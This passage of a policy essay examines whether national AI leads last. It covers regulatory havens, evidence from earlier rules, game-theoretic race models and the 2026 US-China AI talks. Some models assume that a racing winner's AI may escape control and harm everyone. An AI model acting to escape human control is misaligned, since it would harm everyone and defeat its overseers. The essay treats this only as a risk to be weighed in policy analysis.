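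Shulman thinks nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops, often cited as valuable technologies that governments held back, are poor precedents for AI. France gets much of its electricity from nuclear plants, but it could not supply the whole world or sell power at a tenth of the price of fossil fuels. A few permissive countries therefore captured only a small part of the technology's potential benefits. Nor did any country lose the Cold War because it built too few civilian reactors. He makes a similar argument about GM crops. By contrast, an automated economy could start in one place and expand to trading partners, the oceans and eventually space. He thinks nuclear weapons are a better comparison for military pressure, since every great power either built them or relied on an ally that had.

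The UAE's output is about half a trillion dollars a year. A hundredfold increase, which takes between six and seven doublings, would bring it to roughly what the United States and China produce together today. Other governments would have just over a year to react if output doubled every two months, but more than six years if it doubled every year, which is enough time to change their own rules or put pressure on the haven.

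A small haven would also depend on countries with stricter rules. In May 2025, the UAE and American companies announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, but the project needs Nvidia's chips and therefore the US government's permission. That November, the US government allowed the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of these chips. A country that can withhold chips can attach safety conditions to their sale. A haven would escape this control only by making its own chips or finding another supplier, possibly a rival great power.

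Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, raised a different objection, that people who had become ten times richer in a few years would have more to lose and might want to slow down. Better monitoring might also help countries check that others were slowing down. Shulman partly agrees. He has "reasonable hope" that the world would not grow as fast as possible, and suggests it might accept an economy that doubled every year instead of every month. But he doubts that governments would hold growth back much further, and thinks even this would require the great powers to agree, whereas a single country could reject nuclear power on its own.

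Shulman's argument is strongest if growth becomes explosive. At today's growth rates, a haven gains some investment and jobs, but other countries can keep their rules without losing much. Evidence from earlier rules is therefore a better guide to the near future than to a period of explosive growth.

### Whether earlier rules drove activity away

Economists have looked for "pollution havens", places that attract dirty industries through weak environmental rules. Michael Greenstone (2002) studied American counties that had to meet stricter requirements under the Clean Air Act because their air was too dirty. Between 1972 and 1987, their polluting industries lost about 590,000 jobs relative to those in other counties. Some of those jobs moved elsewhere in the United States, so the national loss was smaller.

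Moving abroad is harder, but it happens. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008) examined American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries where pollution control costs had risen most. Josh Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier (2005) help explain why many studies had found little effect. Pollution controls are a small part of most industries' costs, and the industries that pay most for them tend to be the hardest to move.

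American limits on stem-cell research are closer to a rule on AI development. In August 2001, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern (2012) estimated from scientific citations that the United States produced 35 to 40 percent less research than it would have without the restriction. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. American research then recovered, led by scientists at elite universities and those with partners abroad.

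This case suggests that a temporary restriction need not do permanent harm. But the policy limited federal money and did not ban the research. Private donors could still pay for new cell lines, and California voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004. A ban on training large AI models would leave American companies no similar way to continue the work at home.

Companies cannot escape Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, by moving. It applies to any company that handles the data of people in the EU while selling to them, wherever the company is based. Jian Jia, Ginger Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in the EU and the United States. In an early version of their study, covering only the first months, EU start-ups closed about 18 percent fewer deals and raised about 40 percent less money in the average deal than expected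 from the comparison. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and estimated that the law led about a third of apps to disappear and cut the number of new ones by half.

Europeans lost the use of the apps that disappeared, and would-be developers never built others. The apps did not move to another country. The AI Act also applies to companies based abroad, so a company that left Paris for Dubai would still have to comply if it wanted European customers, though it might decide not to serve them. Google, for instance, opened its Bard chatbot to users in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after it did so in the United States and Britain, following questions from Ireland's data-protection regulator. Such delays slow deployment in Europe even if AI companies stay where they are.

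Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy began using tools to get around internet restrictions. This short interruption did little lasting damage to these programmers, but they could easily evade it, and few of them are likely to have depended on ChatGPT so soon after its release.

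Data centres move much more readily than research teams. Singapore paused approvals for new ones from 2019 to 2022 to save land and electricity. Developers went across the strait to Johor in Malaysia, where the capacity built, under construction or planned rose from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than 1,300 in 2024. When xAI needed power for its second large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, it installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, where officials let temporary turbines run for up to a year without a permit.

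These projects moved because of land, power and permits, and AI safety laws had little influence. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco despite SB 53, while some of their largest data centres are in Texas and Indiana. Leaving California would gain them little, because they would still have to obey the law to offer their models there. They would also risk losing staff who did not want to move.

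### Which lead a rule affects

Alexander divides the competition into computing power, models and applications. Different rules affect each, so it isn't useful to ask whether regulation slows AI as a whole.

| Rule on | Example | Lead it slows most directly | Sytsma's range for λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing models | Safety tests under SB 53 | Frontier capability | −0.30 to +0.50 |
| Using models | Yearly assessments under Colorado's 2024 law | Deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
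| Power and building | Permits for data centres | Hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |

Rules on developing the largest models affect only a few very rich companies, and the tests seem cheap. These rules also affect the gap whose λ is most uncertain. If AI research began to speed itself up strongly, even a delay of a few weeks could eventually matter, so a rule that imposes little burden today might need to be reconsidered. But untested models would also be most dangerous in that case, so the possibility of such a speed-up is a poor reason to drop testing altogether.

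Rules on the use of AI reach far more organisations. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as legislators passed it, would require schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for important decisions to assess it every year for discrimination, tell the people affected, and let them appeal. Alexander fears that small organisations will give up on AI or leave the market to one large supplier with good lawyers. He considers this a bigger threat to the American position than safety tests, because China hopes to win through AI applications. Nobody has measured the effect, and the right to appeal may make people more willing to accept AI.

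The negative range for deployment means that a temporary gap fades, but a permanent rule can cause a lasting loss. If a rule reduces the yearly growth of deployment by 0.01 relative to a rival, then at λ = −0.15 the loss builds up to 0.01/0.15, or about 0.07, and stays there until the government changes the rule. However, safer AI might spread faster than unreliable AI, in which case a well-chosen rule on use would reduce the loss or even reverse it.

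Of these rules, permits for power and buildings probably do the most to hold back a country that wants to stay ahead. Furman calls them the most obvious way in which existing regulation holds AI back, although he thinks conflicting state laws may matter more in the long run. A company waiting two years for electricity cannot make up for the delay by working on its next model, since it may lack the chips to train one. In Sytsma's model, a shortage of hardware also limits how much a country gains from deployment. Faster permits could therefore make up for the burden of safety tests many times over, though local residents would lose some of their say over noise, pollution and electricity prices.

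## What a lasting lead would mean for agreements between countries

The United States and China might both be safer if they developed AI more slowly, but neither wants to slow down alone. An agreement would have to hold even when one of them could gain by breaking it. If leads last, a single breach could determine which country is stronger for decades, whereas if leads fade, a country that cheats would gain only a temporary advantage and the other could recover after a few years.

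### Why a promise may not be enough

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided. One of his answers is that a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain once it can demand a better one. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that it explains many kinds of conflict, and that large, rapid shifts in power are the most dangerous.

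Suppose a leader and a follower have benefits worth 100 to divide, 10 now and 90 later. If the follower attacks the leader's data centres now, each side has an even chance of ending up with everything, but each loses 20 in the conflict whoever wins. Each side can therefore expect 50 − 20 = 30 from an attack. Both would prefer a peaceful division that gave the leader 60 and the follower 40.

Now suppose the lead will grow until the leader can keep 80 percent of the later benefits. The follower can expect only 18 of them. Even if the leader hands over all 10 of the present benefits, the follower gets only 28, so it does better by attacking. The leader would promise more, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong. If the leader is equally strong today but its lead will fade, so that the follower can expect 40 percent of the later benefits, the follower gets 36 by waiting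 and has no reason to attack.

AI may make such shifts harder to manage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead and how fast the balance is changing. As a possible remedy, they mention that very capable AI might help countries make binding commitments. But a follower would have to trust a system its rival may have built.

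Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power so far between nuclear states. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even AGI would not allow a reliable first strike or a perfect missile defence. A defender can use decoys and move its weapons at random, and an attacker cannot rehearse the actual strike. If he is right, China's nuclear weapons would protect it from invasion even if it fell far behind in AI, but they would not protect its share of world markets. Most countries have no nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly feared a disarming strike might still attack first.

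### RAND's two-country game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a single choice made by each of two countries. Without knowing the other's decision, each country chooses whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by giving less attention to risk. In the model, exactly one country reaches AGI first.

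The winner receives A, and the other country receives a smaller benefit, B, from adopting the technology later. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for accidents, misuse and conflict. Two countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. Accelerating is then the better choice, whatever the rival does, if

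(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains from better odds of winning. The right side is the harm that haste does to everyone.

Take x = 0.3, B = 20 and c = 10. The table shows what one country can expect for two values of A.

| Choices | Winner gets 100 | Winner gets 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 40 |
| This country accelerates alone | 66 | 38 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
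| Only the rival accelerates | 34 | 22 |

When the winner gets 100, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. When the winner gets 60, the game becomes a coordination game. A country now does worse by accelerating if its rival holds back, so restraint can last. It still takes trust, because each country does better by accelerating if its rival does.

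A country should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will too is above (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, which is 80 percent with the same numbers. If the difference between winning and losing, A − B, fell from 40 to 20, the threshold would drop to 40 percent.

Abraham and colleagues define A as the present value of all future benefits, so it depends on how long a lead lasts. Suppose the winner starts out 8 a year better off than the loser, this advantage grows or fades at the rate λ, and governments discount the future at 3 percent a year. With x and c as before, a small change in λ can change which game the countries are playing.

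| λ | Value of winning over losing (A − B) | Gain from better odds | Shared cost | Can restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 44 | 8.9 | 10 | Yes |
| −0.10 | 62 | 12.3 | 10 | No |
| 0 | 267 | 53 | 10 | No |

The first two values lie within Sytsma's ranges for hardware and deployment. Two governments could therefore agree on the facts about AI's dangers and still disagree about whether a treaty is possible, because one expects leads to fade slightly faster than the other does.

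In a second version of the game, countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and each can threaten to accelerate for good if the other cheats. If restraint and acceleration are equally beneficial until then, this threat sustains restraint as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below c/((0.5 − x)(A − B)). That limit is about 63 percent when the winner gets 100 and the loser 20, but only 19 percent for the lead in the bottom row of the table above. A round is in effect the time it takes to notice cheating, so inspectors have to work faster when leads last longer.

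Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game leaves out a good deal. It gives both countries the same payoffs and the same view of the risks. It also assumes that a follower can't do better than the leader by letting the leader make the mistakes. If a follower could, the reason to race would disappear.

### A pause, or mutual sabotage?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. In their model, a country either pauses to make its AI safe or races. If a country that raced wins, there is a 15 percent chance that its AI escapes control and harms everyone. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the loser gets nothing. C is the cost of uncontrolled AI, measured against the value of a safe win, and σ is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.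 For two equally capable countries, a mutual pause is stable if

C > (W/0.3)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | A mutual pause can hold if C is above | A country pauses even if its rival races if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Letting the loser keep 30 percent of the winner's benefits halves how great the danger must be for countries to pause. Doubling the uncertainty, σ, from 0.1 to 0.2 has the same effect because racing then adds less to a country's chance of winning. Against an equal rival that pauses, racing raises that chance from 50 to 82 percent when σ is 0.1, but only to 68 percent when σ is 0.2.

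These thresholds are low for anyone who thinks uncontrolled AI could end civilisation. But in the model, one country still wins safely when both pause, which describes careful development better than a ban. A ban would deny the prize to both countries, and the model has no payoff for that outcome. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing polls, open letters and the AI safety institutes founded in 2023 and 2024. More recent politics are mixed. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) describes the two presidents' positions in November.

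*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as choosing whether to cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and each addition makes competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only in an extension where risks build up for both countries, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous systems.

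The three models differ on what a cautious country can achieve alone. In Abraham and colleagues' model, it achieves nothing, because both countries suffer the full harm once either accelerates. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger comes from a reckless winner, so a careful country that wins protects everyone, and a country that fears catastrophe enough will pause even while its rival races. Repeating the game helps cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model because countries can punish cheating, but it makes matters worse in Root's, possibly because damage to a rival in one round also weakens it in later ones.

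All three models make cooperation depend on a danger that both countries share and recognise. None of them estimates how large that danger is.

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state might not try to seize AI supremacy because it would expect cyberattacks on its data centres if it did. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a prediction from a recommendation. The prediction is that such threats will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone, and the recommendation is that people should try to bring this balance about. The prediction holds only if China would act to avoid losing all power and the United States would back down to avoid a world war.

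The effect of threatening preventive war depends on how long the lead is expected to last. Few governments would risk a world war to prevent a lead that will be gone in five years, so the threat is believable mainly when the lead looks permanent. But that is also when the leader has the most to gain by ignoring it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to such threats.

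### Making a lead matter less

Governments can try to change the payoffs instead. In RAND's game, raising the loser's payoff works as well as lowering the winner's. If the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 60 instead of 20, each country's expected payoff is 80 if both hold back and 78 if it accelerates alone. The leader could raise the loser's payoff by selling cheap access to its models, or by licensing the medicines and materials they help to discover. Abraham and colleagues cite proposals for an international consortium whose members would get immediate access to the most advanced systems and face penalties for breaking the rules.

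One objection is that access meant for hospitals and factories can also help an army. In the 1950s, Canada and the United States helped India build a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used its plutonium in the nuclear device it tested in 1974. The commitment problem also applies, because a leader that has already won can cut off access whenever it likes. A sensible follower would therefore value a promised 60 at much less.

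Followers therefore have reason to ask for guarantees that the leader cannot take back. The leader could, for example, store copies of advanced models on the follower's territory or place shares in its AI companies with a neutral country. But it could not then withdraw these guarantees to punish a follower that broke the agreement. The two sides could instead exchange smaller concessions in stages, so that neither risks much at once, but they would still have to agree on who goes first. In 1946, under the Baruch Plan, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs after an international inspection system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy the bombs first, and the plan failed.

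Verification would help with all of these arrangements by making each side more confident that the other is complying and shortening the time in which either could benefit from cheating. AI is difficult to verify because the same models and chips serve civilian and military purposes. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe conclude that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest a cartel of leading states and companies should instead make military AI recognisable, for instance with watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to profitable markets.

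Labeling military AI systems is a more realistic aim than inspecting every system, but it achieves less. Labels would not limit how capable military systems become, and a state that planned to cheat would have good reason to disguise them. Much of an AI lead also comes from civilian work, which the labels would not cover.

A country can prepare for a rival's lead without anyone's agreement. Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States make its own AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or restrict the pace of progress. They draw on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If a country can withstand its rival's advantage in this way, the rival gains less by winning, and the country has less reason to strike first or take risks to keep up.

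The strategy's great advantage is that it requires no trust. But a country may need AI nearly as good as the best to counter it, and would then have to race anyway. Some countermeasures, such as the ability to disable enemy systems, would also look like preparations for an attack. And the strategy protects mainly against war and coercion. A country could be safe from both and still lose its export markets, and the follower countries in Sytsma's analysis could rarely stop a self-improving leader once the income gap was large.

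### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI, but neither has accepted any limit on developing it. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the closely matching written statements that both governments issued afterwards. The governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

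Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese statement calls it AI. Berkowitz also notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, say the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

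Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that any military decision that uses AI should involve humans. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not "be autonomous for major military actions".

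This second agreement provides a much weaker basis for later enforcement than the first. AsiaOne cites no written text for it, only Bessent's interview. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement does not specify whether a person must approve each strike or only the start of an operation, and outsiders would have great difficulty checking either.

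| Subject | Written down by both governments | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September) | Yes | What it could decide |
| Channel for incidents (September) | Yes | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | No text cited | What they are |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | No text cited | What counts as involvement, and how to check it |

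None of these steps requires either country to give up a lead, which helps to explain why they were possible. A telephone line is useful even if the other side cannot be trusted, and perhaps more useful in that case. The two countries continued to compete for the lead during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent saw no conflict between the talks and the restrictions. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

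### Whether a lead helps in negotiations

Bessent also told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Anthropic's argument that a lead gives more time for safety also applies to diplomacy. A country that is ahead can slow down without immediately losing its position, and it can offer chips and access in return for restraint.

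Roussel and colleagues' model supports part of this. In the model, a lead makes the leader more willing to keep to a mutual pause but makes the follower less willing. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, two equal countries will keep to the pause if C is above 1.6. If one country is far enough ahead to win 73 percent of the time when both pause, its threshold falls to 0.4, but the follower's rises to 2.8 because the follower is likely to lose unless it cuts corners. If the loser gets 30 percent of the winner's benefits, the follower's threshold falls to 1.7, so a leader that wants to use its lead for safety should expect to share the benefits.

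Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that a faster and more open race could also reduce danger by shortening the riskiest period, the one before AGI arrives, when states have to guess what their rivals can do. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that haste is the danger, since companies already neglect safety and security to keep up with competitors. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, and governments that believe the winner will keep its advantage are unlikely to be open.

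Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States should not race for a lead at all, because it might lose, it might provoke a war by seeming about to win, or both countries might lose control of what they build. They see little sign that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If so, an American effort to get far ahead could make China determined to race.

Beliefs about whether an AI lead would last shaped the advice people gave in a set of RAND exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six role-play sessions in which participants advised an imaginary US president after learning that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses, while those who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of the American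 lead for an understanding with China. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage would last, which nobody can yet do reliably. Six role-play sessions are weak evidence of what a real government would do.

Whether a lead is expected to grow or fade also affects when each side should want a deal. If the lead is fading, the leader should want a deal now, while its position is strongest, and the follower gains by waiting. If the lead is growing, the follower should want a deal immediately and the leader can hope for better terms later, although delay also gives the follower more reason to attack. Since neither government knows which is the case (the sign of λ), both might want an early agreement, the leader in case it loses its lead and the follower in case it never catches up.
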